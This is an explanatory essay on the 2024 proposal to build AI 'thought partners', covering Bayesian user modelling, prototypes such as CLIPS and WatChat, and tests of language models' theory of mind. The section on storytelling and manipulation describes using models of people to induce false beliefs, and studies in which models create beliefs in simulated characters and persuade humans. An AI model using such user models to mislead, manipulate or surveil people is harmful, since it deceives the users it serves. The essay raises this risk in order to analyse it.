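# AI systems as thought partners: the proposal to build machines that learn and think with people

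## What a thought partner is and why the authors want one

A thought partner is a person or an AI system that works with someone to advance some part of their thinking, such as planning a project, learning a subject or weighing a decision. Colleagues, teachers and friends have always played this role. *Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes that engineers should design AI systems to play it too. The paper was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. Its thirteen authors work in engineering, computer science, data science, psychology, and brain and cognitive sciences, most of them at Cambridge, Princeton, MIT and New York University.

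The authors want a partner that understands its user, that the user can understand, and that shares an accurate model of the world with the user. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, show some of these abilities some of the time. The authors doubt that making these models larger will make the abilities dependable. They would rather build the abilities in, using explicit models of the person and the task that draw on cognitive science, the study of how minds work.

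### From "like people" to "with people"

The title adapts that of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), in which Lake, Ullman and colleagues asked what the neural networks of the day lacked compared with a human learner. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, co-wrote both papers.

One of their two test cases was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A network that learned by trial and error played for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional gamer did after about two hours of practice. Improved versions nearly caught up with the gamer but also needed hundreds of hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within twenty minutes. A person who knows the game can also try to lose it, or to beat a friend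 by only a few points, while the network would need retraining for each new goal.

Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to model-building. People work out what the objects in the game do and what the goal is, and they can use that model for any purpose. The network had learned patterns that linked pixels to moves. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a human player brings years of experience and the network starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because machines need that kind of prior knowledge, above all an intuitive grasp of physical objects and other people's minds.

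The 2024 paper still calls for machines that build models, but they must now model the person they work with as well as the task. Collins and colleagues want these systems to be "human-centric", meaning that they fit the way people think, but not necessarily "human-like".

### Partner, tool or agent

The paper's glossary loosely defines a thought partner as any person or machine that helps someone else get further with their thinking, which is broad enough to include a pocket calculator. A diagram in the paper gives a stricter meaning. Alice has beliefs about the world and about her partner, and together they make a "product of thought", such as a program, a story or a treatment plan. The diagram shows a human partner or a machine thought partner as having beliefs about Alice too, but not a machine that is only a tool. Ilia Sucholutsky reads the diagram the same way on the research page *Safe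 and trustworthy thought partners*, where he says a partnership requires beliefs about the other party and a shared product.

An agent that works alone falls outside the definition for a different reason. Its results may be excellent, but nobody has thought anything through with it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI agents by the role they leave to the user. A "collaborator" plans and carries out tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. An "observer" can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, describes an agent whose user is an observer as making all decisions on its own. These scales measure who holds control, which is only part of what makes a thought partner, since an agent could hand over its work on request and still contain no representation of what its user knows or wants.

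A calculator is a very good tool, but it is not a thought partner. It helps to produce a sum, and its owner understands what it does, but it has no information about why the owner wants the sum or whether they typed a 7 instead of a 1.

A code completer is harder to classify. At the time of the paper, GitHub Copilot specialised in suggesting the next lines of a program. Collins and colleagues complained that such assistants often missed the programmer's intentions and produced bugs, a particular danger for beginners. By their standard, Copilot was nearer to a tool than a thought partner. Coding products have since taken on far more of the work, but that does not make them more of a partner. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists two coding agents, Devin and SWE Agent, among those that turn to the user only for approval or when something goes wrong.

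Tutoring software counts as a thought partner if it infers from a wrong answer which idea the pupil has misunderstood and picks the next problem to check that guess, because it then has beliefs about the pupil. Software that only marks answers and sets exercises in a fixed order does not count.

A human colleague is usually a thought partner, but a brilliant specialist whose advice nobody else can follow makes a poor one. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who worked together for years. The paper leaves open whether a machine could deserve to be called a partner without something like personhood.

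### What the authors ask of a partner

Speed, cost, accuracy and fairness matter in any tool. Collins and colleagues think a thought partner differs from other tools in its relationship to the user, and they phrase their three requirements, or desiderata, in terms of that relationship.

"You understand me" means that the system represents the user's goals, plans, beliefs (including false ones) and limits on time and memory, and adapts to them. It should work differently with an expert, a layperson and a child. In an example from the University of Chicago's *Rethinking AI as a Thought Partner*, a partner that takes account of a doctor's time pressure and diagnostic habits would suggest a few useful steps and leave out what the doctor already knows.

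The "I understand you" criterion means that the user should be able to understand the system's behaviour and language. For example, when a kitchen robot reaches across the counter, the cook should be able to tell what it is reaching for and get out of the way.

"We understand the world" requires the system to get its facts right and to share a representation of the task with its user. A diagnostic program might meet only the first requirement if it predicted illness very well from patterns that no doctor recognises. The doctor would then have an answer but no shared reasoning to discuss. The "we" also implies that the pair should achieve more than the sum of what each brings.

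The requirements can conflict. In the 2026 paper, Collins and colleagues observe that a system simple enough to be predictable may add little to what its user could do alone, while one optimised purely to fill gaps in human ability may become so complex that people cannot tell when to use it.

The 2024 authors name five modes of collaborative thought in which such a partner could help, without claiming that the list is complete:

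- planning: making joint decisions, dividing up work, helping someone reach a goal
- learning: solving problems together, finding gaps in knowledge, setting new problems
- deliberation: debate, critical review, reaching consensus
- sense-making: explaining, visualising and analysing data
- creation and ideation: co-design, brainstorming, criticising ideas

### The argument

In outline the case for building thought partners in the authors' way runs as follows.

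1. A good thought partnership needs all three kinds of understanding.
2. Scaling up language models on human data and feedback does not deliver them robustly.
3. Structured models from cognitive science can deliver them.

Designers should therefore build the three kinds of understanding in explicitly.

The authors use examples to support their claim about what partnership needs. A programmer whose code doesn't work as expected wants to know why, and a good answer depends on what the programmer wrongly believes. A writer's partner has to grasp both the writer's intentions and how an audience will take the story. This is a persuasive account of what good human collaborators do. It is weaker evidence about what makes a system useful, since calculators help people enormously without understanding them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a system that meets the three requirements helps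 people more than one that does not.

The claim about scaling depends on the word "robustly". Collins and colleagues grant that training on human text, demonstrations and feedback yields systems that accurately imitate human behaviour, including fluent prose. They deny that such systems reliably reason about the world and other minds as a partner should, and they expect abilities that emerge as a side effect of other training to be brittle. Their evidence came from the language models of 2023 and early 2024, so this premise is the one most likely to become outdated. Three of these researchers sounded more optimistic seven months after the 2024 paper. In *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025) wrote that "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 increasingly make it possible for people to learn, create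 and plan with AI. That does not settle whether the abilities are robust, but it means the premise can't rest on evidence from the older models.

The authors still use language models in their alternative, for instance to turn a user's words into a structured model, or to estimate how likely a person with a particular goal would be to say a particular sentence. The dispute is over whether the machine's model of its user should be an explicit structure that people can inspect and edit, or be spread through the weights of a neural network. As evidence that the explicit approach works, they offer prototypes, including WatChat for programming and CLIPS for joint physical tasks, but they concede that no medical system yet meets their requirements.

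A structured model that handles one kitchen or one programming language well is also far from a partner that can cope with whatever its user brings up next, and the argument does not fully show how to get from one to the other. The authors answer that machines can learn such models from data, or that language models can write them. If neither method works, all three premises could be true of small, well-defined tasks without the conclusion holding for conversation in general.

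### Four ideas from cognitive science

The authors' toolkit rests on a few concepts that recur throughout their work.

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis *h* begins with a prior probability, P(*h*), which expresses how plausible it is before any data come in. The likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), is the probability of seeing the data *d* if *h* is true. To get the new, "posterior" probability, one multiplies the two and divides by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses:

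P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*)

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. The day may turn out sunny, it may rain, or there may be a forest fire nearby. Suppose the prior probabilities are 70% for sun, 28% for rain and 2% for fire, and that grey clouds appear on 10% of sunny days but on 80% of days with rain or a fire. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.07, 0.224 and 0.016, and dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of about 23% for sun, 72% for rain and 5% for fire. Fire explains the clouds as well as rain does, but its posterior is much lower because its prior was.

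When a situation has too many possibilities to work out by hand, researchers write a probabilistic program, which is computer code with random choices in it that describes how observations could have come about. *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, uses tug-of-war as an example. In its program, every player has a fixed strength, any player may be lazy in a given match, and the team that pulls harder wins. Each run of the program simulates a match. To infer the players' strengths from a real result, the computer can run the program many times, discard the runs that don't match the result, and look at the strengths in the runs that remain. If Ann beats Bob and Bob then beats three other people, Ann looks strong, even though she has pulled only once. Learning that Bob wasn't trying against her weakens that conclusion. The same few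 lines of code handle new players and bigger teams. This method is too slow for large problems, so much of the engineering in the field goes into faster ones.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes the standard test. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, and while she is away someone moves it to a cupboard. Children are asked where she will look when she comes back. Young children say the cupboard, because that is where the toy is. Typically during the preschool years, they come to see that Jill will act on what she believes, and say the drawer. A machine needs the same ability to meet the requirement "you understand me" when the user believes something false. In Bayesian terms, beliefs and goals are hidden causes of a person's actions and can be inferred from them.

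Resource-rationality is the view that people reason about as well as their limited time, memory and attention allow. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, take the standard from computer science, where the best program for a given machine is one that performs at least as well as any other program the machine could run. It makes no sense to compare a mind with an ideal reasoner that has endless time. A hungry visitor in a strange town who takes the first decent restaurant instead of reading every menu in the street may be choosing sensibly, given the time and effort that searching takes. Lieder and Griffiths trace this strategy of settling for the first good enough option to the economist Herbert Simon. A thought partner designed for users who choose this way would put its best suggestion first.

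Not all psychologists accept this picture of the mind, and Collins and colleagues admit that some communities within cognitive science may reject parts of it. In the 1970s Kahneman and Tversky showed that people often ignore base rates when judging probabilities, though the prior is supposed to supply them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defenders reply that Bayesian models do better on tasks such as sorting objects into categories or judging causes, and that even an imperfect model helps show where people depart from it. Critics also object that the models describe an ideal solution without explaining the mental process behind it, and that the freedom to choose priors makes the theory too flexible.

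"Building Machines that Learn and Think with People" responds that its ideas have great engineering potential whichever account of the mind is right. This seems fair for mental processes, since a machine can predict its user well without copying them. Departures from rationality are a more practical problem, because a partner that assumes sound reasoning will misjudge people just where they need help, and resource-rationality has to prove useful here. The problem with priors is also worse outside the laboratory. A psychologist can revise a prior after seeing the results of an experiment, but a thought partner needs one before its user has done anything. If it assumes a beginner and meets an expert, its inferences will be wrong until the user's behaviour supplies enough evidence to correct them.

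## How a machine can model the person it works with

The simplest prior treats all of a user's possible goals as equally likely. CLIPS, one of the prototypes that Collins and colleagues offer as evidence for their approach, starts with this prior. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues designed CLIPS to follow requests that make sense only in context (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024).

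The main test is a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. A player wants one of four gems, which often lie behind locked doors. Keys open doors of the same colour, and a robot can help by fetching keys or opening doors. If the player says "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are three red keys, the robot has to work out which gem the player wants.

### Inferring a goal from words and actions

Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and looks for a goal that would make them sensible. To do this, CLIPS uses a probabilistic program that describes how a cooperative person behaves:

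1. The person has a goal. Before any evidence comes in, all goals have the same probability.
2. The person makes a joint plan for reaching it, which covers the helper's moves as well as their own.
3. The person carries out their part of the plan, with occasional mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βQ), where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal by way of that action and β sets how reliably the person picks cheap actions. At β = 0 they would act at random.
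4. Now and then the person speaks and mentions a few important steps of the plan. A language model estimates how likely they would be to express those steps in the words that CLIPS has received.

The joint plan saves a lot of computation, because the robot doesn't have to reason about what the person thinks the robot thinks, and so on. It also lets CLIPS interpret sentences that mix both partners' jobs, such as "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?"

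CLIPS then runs this program backwards, applying Bayesian inference to what the person has done and said. Leaving out the details of the plan, and writing ∝ for "is proportional to", the rule is:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Finally, CLIPS computes the cost of each possible action under each goal, averages each action's costs weighted by the goals' probabilities, and takes the action with the lowest average.

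Collins and colleagues give the example of a cook who asks for help with the vegetables while kneading dough, from which CLIPS can infer that the cook is making pizza. In a version with invented numbers, suppose dinner is equally likely to be pizza or salad. A cook making pizza kneads dough with probability 0.8, and a cook making salad does so with probability 0.1. The pizza cook says "prepare the vegetables" with probability 0.5, and the salad cook says it with probability 0.9.

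If the assistant observes only the request, pizza scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and salad 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the probability of pizza is 0.25 / 0.70, or 36%. If it also detects the kneading, pizza scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 and salad 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the probability of pizza rises to 82%.

The assistant can slice mushrooms for a pizza, wash lettuce for a salad, or chop tomatoes, which go into both. Suppose preparing the wrong ingredient delays dinner by ten minutes, and starting with the tomatoes delays it by three, whichever dish the person is making.

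| Assistant's action | Delay if pizza | Delay if salad | Expected delay, request only | Expected delay, request and kneading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice mushrooms | 0 min | 10 min | 6.4 min | 1.8 min |
| Wash lettuce | 10 min | 0 min | 3.6 min | 8.2 min |
| Chop tomatoes | 3 min | 3 min | 3.0 min | 3.0 min |

If the assistant has only the request to go on, it should chop tomatoes, even though salad is the more likely dish. Once it detects the kneading, it should slice mushrooms. CLIPS makes the same kind of choice in one of the mazes. When the player asks for a red door to be opened and there are two, CLIPS picks the one that leads to both gems the player might want.

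The assistant must not treat its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, because the person did not choose them. Suppose the assistant has stood still so far. According to the program, a helper stands still when the joint plan leaves it nothing to do. If the assistant counted its own idleness as evidence, it would infer that the cook is making something that needs no help, and it would keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore leave the probability of the assistant's actions out of the update. They write this with the "do-operator" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes setting a variable from observing it.

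### How well CLIPS infers goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 maze problems and 25 problems set in a simulated household. In one household problem, a person puts out three plates and asks for forks and knives without saying how many. The researchers recruited 100 people online, who each judged 15 of the maze problems.

In the mazes, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the human raters. A perfect score was impossible because the clues sometimes fit several gems. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, averaged 0.29, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four gems. CLIPS's goal judgments correlated at 0.93 with the average human judgment. The probability CLIPS gave the true goal fell to 0.55 with words alone and to 0.31 with actions alone. In the household problems, which had no human raters, CLIPS scored 0.63.

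GPT-4V was given only a still image of the final scene, and it is now an old model. CLIPS's own results also warrant caution, because the person it helped was simulated and planned jointly with the robot, just as CLIPS assumes people do. A real user who changes their mind halfway, or who never had a plan, would be harder to help.

CLIPS also doesn't scale as it stands, because it enumerates every possible goal. That works for four gems but not for everything a person might want to do in a kitchen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sampling the more likely hypotheses instead. They also want future versions to ask questions when the goal is unclear, as a human helper would.

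### Finding the mistake behind a question

CLIPS assumes that its user knows the layout of the maze. A programmer who is confused by their own program has a false belief about something, and WatChat tries to infer that belief.

In the programming language JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text. Chandra, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *WatChat*, point out that "because the specification says so" would be a correct but unhelpful explanation. A good explanation corrects the belief that made the result surprising to the programmer.

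WatChat represents misunderstandings as faulty versions of a programming language's rules. It searches for faulty rules under which the program would produce a different result from the real one. Many sets of rules would do that, so WatChat uses a prior that assigns some misunderstandings a higher probability than others. The JavaScript version can search about four billion possible combinations of beliefs in milliseconds.

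If several explanations are equally good, WatChat asks a question, such as whether the programmer expected an empty list. If the answer is yes, the programmer probably thinks that the plus sign joins lists, and WatChat explains that the plus sign turns them into text and joins the text. The programmer may then ask why the result has no brackets. This points to a second mistake, and WatChat explains that lists lose their outer brackets when JavaScript converts them to text.

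Chandra and colleagues built another version for Git, a program that keeps track of changes to files. They collected explanations of 11 surprising results, six in JavaScript and five in Git, from 25 people and from GPT-4. Four of the authors checked the answers for false claims and found them in 35% of GPT-4's explanations, 6% of the people's and none of WatChat's. On average, GPT-4's answers were more than four times as long as the others.

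WatChat's perfect score follows from its design, since it draws its statements from a correct model of the programming language. More importantly, the study did not test whether the explanations make programmers less confused. It only compared them with what people write when they try to be helpful.

Collins and colleagues say that WatChat understands the user by inferring the user's mistake, and that the user understands WatChat through its explanation. The second claim is a stretch, because the programmer learns about JavaScript rather than about WatChat. WatChat's question about what the programmer expected is better support for that claim, because it shows the user what the program has assumed about them and lets them correct it. CLIPS stores its guesses in an equally readable form but has no way to show them to the user.

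WatChat can only find misunderstandings that its designers have provided for. In many of the Git scenarios, its explanations made fewer points than people's did, and Chandra and colleagues treat the missing points as a guide to what they should add. The effort of adding them may be worthwhile in teaching, because *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred students' misconceptions better than simple baselines but worse than methods that model misconceptions explicitly.

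Users are also often unsure of what they tell a machine. Katherine Collins studied this in her 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Study and Design of Human-AI Thought Partnerships*, using concept-based models. These models classify an image by identifying features that people can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing, so a person can correct a feature. Collins found that they handle people's stated uncertainty poorly. Training them on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels made them more robust but did not fully solve the problem. Asking people for too many alternatives weakened the learning signal, while asking for too few made the systems brittle.

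### What language models can infer without an explicit model

The comparisons with GPT-4 are out of date. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 against LIRAS, a successor to CLIPS in which a language model writes the description of the situation and a separate program does the Bayesian inference. On two-player mazes like those in the CLIPS study, o3's judgments correlated with people's at 0.81 and LIRAS's at 0.78, so the explicit model no longer had the advantage that CLIPS had shown over GPT-4 on this kind of task.

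LIRAS matched human judgments more closely than o3 in two other tasks. In one, a student walks around a campus but cannot see every food truck, and the observer has to infer where the student believes the trucks are. o3's correlation with human judgments was 0.52 and LIRAS's was 0.80. In the other, an astronaut makes detours to pick up packages, and the observer has to infer how much each package is worth to the astronaut. o3's correlation was 0.33 and LIRAS's was 0.87, although o3 was slightly better at inferring which terrain the astronaut found tiring. Psychologists had already modelled both tasks successfully with hand-built Bayesian programs, so the tasks were well suited to LIRAS.

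Another test supports explicit inference more directly. LIRAS uses a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write its descriptions. When Ying and colleagues had Gemini answer the questions from those same descriptions, without the inference program, the correlation on the student's beliefs fell from 0.80 to 0.03. Gemini's errors therefore did not come only from misreading the pictures.

Results for newer models depend a lot on the test. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play games against computer opponents. GPT-5 did about as well as people in a game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. It scored higher than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors. It also scored better against opponents that reasoned more deeply about its moves, while people scored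 worse against them.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, the sensible choice was a common word unrelated to either job, and Gemini struggled to find it unless the prompt told it to reflect on what the other player knew. Most smaller models did much worse and often confused their own knowledge with their partner's.

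A model can play a game well without tracking the other players' beliefs, for example by picking up regularities in their moves. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated the two abilities using a hide-and-seek game against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. When GPT-5.4 was given its opponent's current belief, it chose the best move 96% of the time, compared with 67% without it. When it had to infer that belief from the record of play, its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. The experiments were small and the game was very simple, but inferring beliefs matters most for a thought partner because users do not list their beliefs.

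Questions about what one person believes about another's beliefs remain difficult for AI models too. In September 2026, *Beyond Belief Nesting* tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,800 items. Both got about 59% right with step-by-step prompting and 70–71% with a method developed for the paper. The main runs did not use extended thinking, so these may not be the models' best scores.

Consistency is a separate problem. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o two versions of a problem with the same logic. In one, a character chose between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a distant basket. In the other, the choice was between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in ninety. GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. The test dates from November 2024, and newer models may well do better.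 Special training might also help, but *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) warns that a model can learn to choose like a Bayesian reasoner without having the beliefs that would justify its choices.

The claim that language models don't reliably understand their users has therefore narrowed since 2024, but part of it still holds. These models use information about a person's beliefs well, but are less reliable at inferring those beliefs from behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes a different weakness in explicit models: designers have to specify by hand how the world works, what people value and how they act, and accuracy can drop when people don't behave as specified.

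A robot partner described in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) combines the two approaches. For each goal the person might have, a language model predicts what they would do, compares this with what they did, and updates the goal's probability. Nobody has to program a model of how the person plans, and the robot still keeps a readable list of goals and probabilities. Like CLIPS, it needs a list of candidate goals to begin with.

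### Storytelling and manipulation

Storytellers also model the minds of their audience. Viewers do inverse planning when they infer what a character wants from how it acts. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a program that reverses this process. The animator decides what the audience should infer, and the program searches for movements that would lead them to infer it. Mimes do something similar when they move in ways that only an invisible wall would explain. The paper reports experimental evidence that the resulting animations were effective.

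This method does not require the inference to be true. The same search could find a message that would lead a customer or voter to believe whatever someone wants them to believe. Collins and colleagues call models of humans "inherently dual-use" and warn that people could use them to mislead, surveil or manipulate.

One reply is that language models can already do this without an explicit model of the person. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to create particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform people. All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, but it may only mean that hiding an event from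 someone is harder than letting them see it.

Persuasion may not require theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), o3 tried to persuade a bot that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 first had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. Yet it was better than human persuaders at persuading people, probably because people, unlike the bot, respond to rhetoric. Its lead was statistically significant when the researchers had shown the persuaders what the target knew and valued. A good user model would supply that information, so explicit models could still make a persuasive system more dangerous.

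The main safeguard in these systems is that others can inspect them. CLIPS keeps its estimate of the user's goal separate from the rule for choosing actions, so a reviewer can check that the rule minimises the user's effort and doesn't promote a belief that suits the system's owner. This only works if the owner allows the inspection. It also gives no protection against surveillance, because an advertiser can use a readable record of what a person wants and wrongly believes as easily as a reviewer can.

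## How person and machine can share a model of the world

CLIPS and WatChat both rely on a description of the task that their designers wrote by hand. This falls short of the goal that "we understand the world", because a hand-written model covers only the variables its author foresaw. A model of tug-of-war that includes only strength and effort can estimate who is strong, but it can't use the information that a player has pulled a muscle.

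People handle such news easily by picking the few relevant facts out of everything they know and fitting them together. Two papers led by the cognitive scientist Lionel Wong try to give machines this ability. In the first, people can talk to an existing model in plain English, and in the second, the machine writes the model as well.

### From sentences to code

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) call their method "rational meaning construction". A language model translates each sentence into a line of a probabilistic program, and a separate inference procedure computes what follows from the program.

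Their main example is again tug-of-war, with a program the researchers wrote themselves. In this version, players' strengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and each player has a "laziness" between 0 and 1. The researchers gave this program and a few sample translations to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Codex translated statements into "condition" lines, which rule out simulated tournaments that don't fit the facts, and questions into "query" lines, which get an answer from the remaining simulations.

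In the story, Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then both together. From 1,000 simulations that fit these results, the program estimates Josh's strength at a little under 70 and gives a newcomer, Gabe, a 24% chance of beating him. Gabe then wins. The program rates Gabe higher if the user says Josh is rarely lazy than if the user says Josh is often lazy.

Codex also had to put numbers on vague words. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. There is no correct threshold, but a user can find the 60 in the program and change it. The translation lost other shades of meaning. The phrase "even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the program had no variable for cooperation, so the translation recorded only that they lost.

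The method also works for physical scenes. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), an essay in *Daedalus*, describes a study in which a language model turned descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table into code for a physics simulation. People judged which colour would fall off if someone bumped the table, and the simulations predicted their judgments almost as well as an earlier model that worked from pictures.

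In all these cases, somebody had to write at least part of the world model first. Wong and colleagues list sentences that would need a bigger tug-of-war model, such as ones saying that players tire over a tournament or that the winners get $10,000. Later in the paper, they explore how language could add new concepts and even build whole new models.

### Writing a new model for each question

The second paper makes that its main task. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, begin with an ideal reasoner who answers a question by using everything they know. If *A* is the answer, *τ* the problem and *K* all the reasoner's background knowledge, the ideal is to compute P(*A* | *τ*, *K*). This is usually far too much work, and most of *K* is irrelevant anyway. The researchers suggest that people build a small model *M*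 from the relevant part of their knowledge and reason inside it, so that

P(*A* | *M*) ≈ P(*A* | *τ*, *K*)

They call any system that does this a model synthesis architecture, or MSA. It is both a hypothesis about the mind and a design for a machine. Their prototype uses the language model Llama-3.1-70B to build the models and the probabilistic programming language WebPPL to run them.

One of their puzzles describes a canoe tournament. Fey and Ollie lose the first race to Lane and Jamie, more races follow, and the reader has to say where Fey would rank in strength among 100 random athletes. The prototype answers in five steps:

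1. **Parse.** Llama translates each sentence into code. The first result becomes `condition(lost({team1: ['fey', 'ollie'], team2: ['lane', 'jamie'], race: 1}))`, and the question becomes a call to a function named `intrinsic_strength_rank`. So far these functions are only names, because nothing defines them yet.
2. **Retrieve background knowledge.** Llama describes in English what matters in a canoe race. In one such description, strength varies from athlete to athlete, stronger athletes tend to try harder, and the team with the higher average speed wins. Llama drafts eight descriptions, scores them, and passes on the best.
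3. **Draw the dependencies.** With each description, Llama lists which variables depend on which. An athlete's speed depends on strength and effort, a team's speed on its members' speeds, and the result on both teams' speeds.
4. **Write the program.** Llama turns the description and the list into WebPPL code, which defines the functions that the first step left open. The prototype accepts the first program that runs.
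5. **Infer.** WebPPL runs the program and looks up Fey's rank in 1,000 simulated tournaments that fit the reported results.

The answer is a range of possible ranks. Fey may be weak, but perhaps Ollie is weak, or Fey wasn't trying, or Lane and Jamie are very good. The later races make some of these explanations more likely than others.

The answer also depends on numbers that Llama made up. In one canoe program, the probability of making little effort is 0.05 for strong athletes, 0.8 for weak ones and 0.2 for those in between. If the three types are equally common, learning that Fey hardly tried raises the probability that Fey is weak from 33% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05), or 76%. Someone who has watched strong canoeists coast through early heats would think 0.05 is too low, and could find that number in the program and correct it. They couldn't do this if a language model output only an answer.

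New facts go through the same steps. In a tug-of-war puzzle, a participant added that Ness had taken an energy drink that had just taken effect. Llama wrote that such a drink affects the match in which the athlete takes it, then added a line of code that multiplies the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. A win in that match is then weaker evidence that Ness is strong, because the drink partly explains it. The same line would also work for paddling strength in a canoe race.

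The results were less good for a new fact about canoeing, a participant's statement that Quinn was a newcomer with far fewer hours on the water than anyone else. One of the resulting programs defined an inexperienced racer as someone whose strength and effort are both below a threshold. This definition rules out a strong beginner who tries hard, and it omits technique, which beginners most obviously lack.

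A canoeist who could read the code would spot this immediately. Most users can't read code, and they can't safely rely on the English description instead. In some runs, the description said the result depended on the teams' average speeds, but the program did not compute an average. A user who checked only the English would have approved a different model from the one the computer ran.

### How closely the models match human judgment

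Wong and colleagues tested the prototype on the "Model Olympics", a set of puzzles about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each puzzle came with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy on a particular occasion, and the results of future matches. People gave five answers to each question on a sliding scale, so they could show how unsure they were.

| Experiment | What the puzzle explained | Puzzles | People who judged them |
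|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The relevant variables and how they affect the result | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | The names of the main variables, with few details | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new fact from another participant | 9 | 20 |

A separate group of 20 people wrote the new facts for the third experiment. The researchers compared the prototype with Llama answering directly and with Llama reasoning step by step in words. In the first two experiments, they also compared it with a hand-written program for each sport. They measured how well the average answers correlated with people's and how much the full distributions of answers differed.

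In all three experiments, the prototype generally matched people about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. It was closer to people than Llama alone, except in biathlon, where the two did about equally well. Its lead was largest in the third experiment, where the hand-written programs could not be used because they had no variables for the new facts. Llama alone tended to give upsets too much weight. A single loss to a slower athlete could reverse its ranking of the two, even when the other results supported the opposite ranking.

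This is good evidence that a machine can write a usable small model without a scientist's help, but weaker evidence that explicit inference beats a language model. The prototype's prompts included finished programs for the other two sports, and in all three sports one trait stays constant while another varies from match to match. Llama on its own received only the participants' instructions and the puzzle, so some of the prototype's lead may come from the examples. People also disagreed with one another a lot, so "as close as people are to each other" is a fairly loose standard.

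The third experiment was less open-ended than it sounds. Of the 81 facts that participants invented, the researchers kept nine, all about a single athlete, and left out general conditions such as rain. The prototype also did not account for an injury's effect on later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made code for "before" and "after". The researchers did not test a reasoning model. Wong and colleagues expect the leading ones to do better on these puzzles, but also to write better programs if an MSA used them. This comparison matters because, in the LIRAS tests, o3 had caught up with explicit inference on mazes but remained far behind on beliefs.

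A system can also match human judgment and still be wrong. The athletes are fictional, so there is no true answer about Fey's strength. A thought partner needs to predict what its user will conclude from a piece of news. But if people ignore base rates, as Kahneman and Tversky found they often do, a system that matches them perfectly will repeat the mistake when it should point it out. Wong and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate test for future systems.

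Neither project showed a person being helped. The 2023 tug-of-war dialogues are demonstrations, and in the Model Olympics the people and the programs answered separately. No participant read a program's assumptions, disputed them or changed their mind because of them.

### Tenenbaum's case against relying on scale

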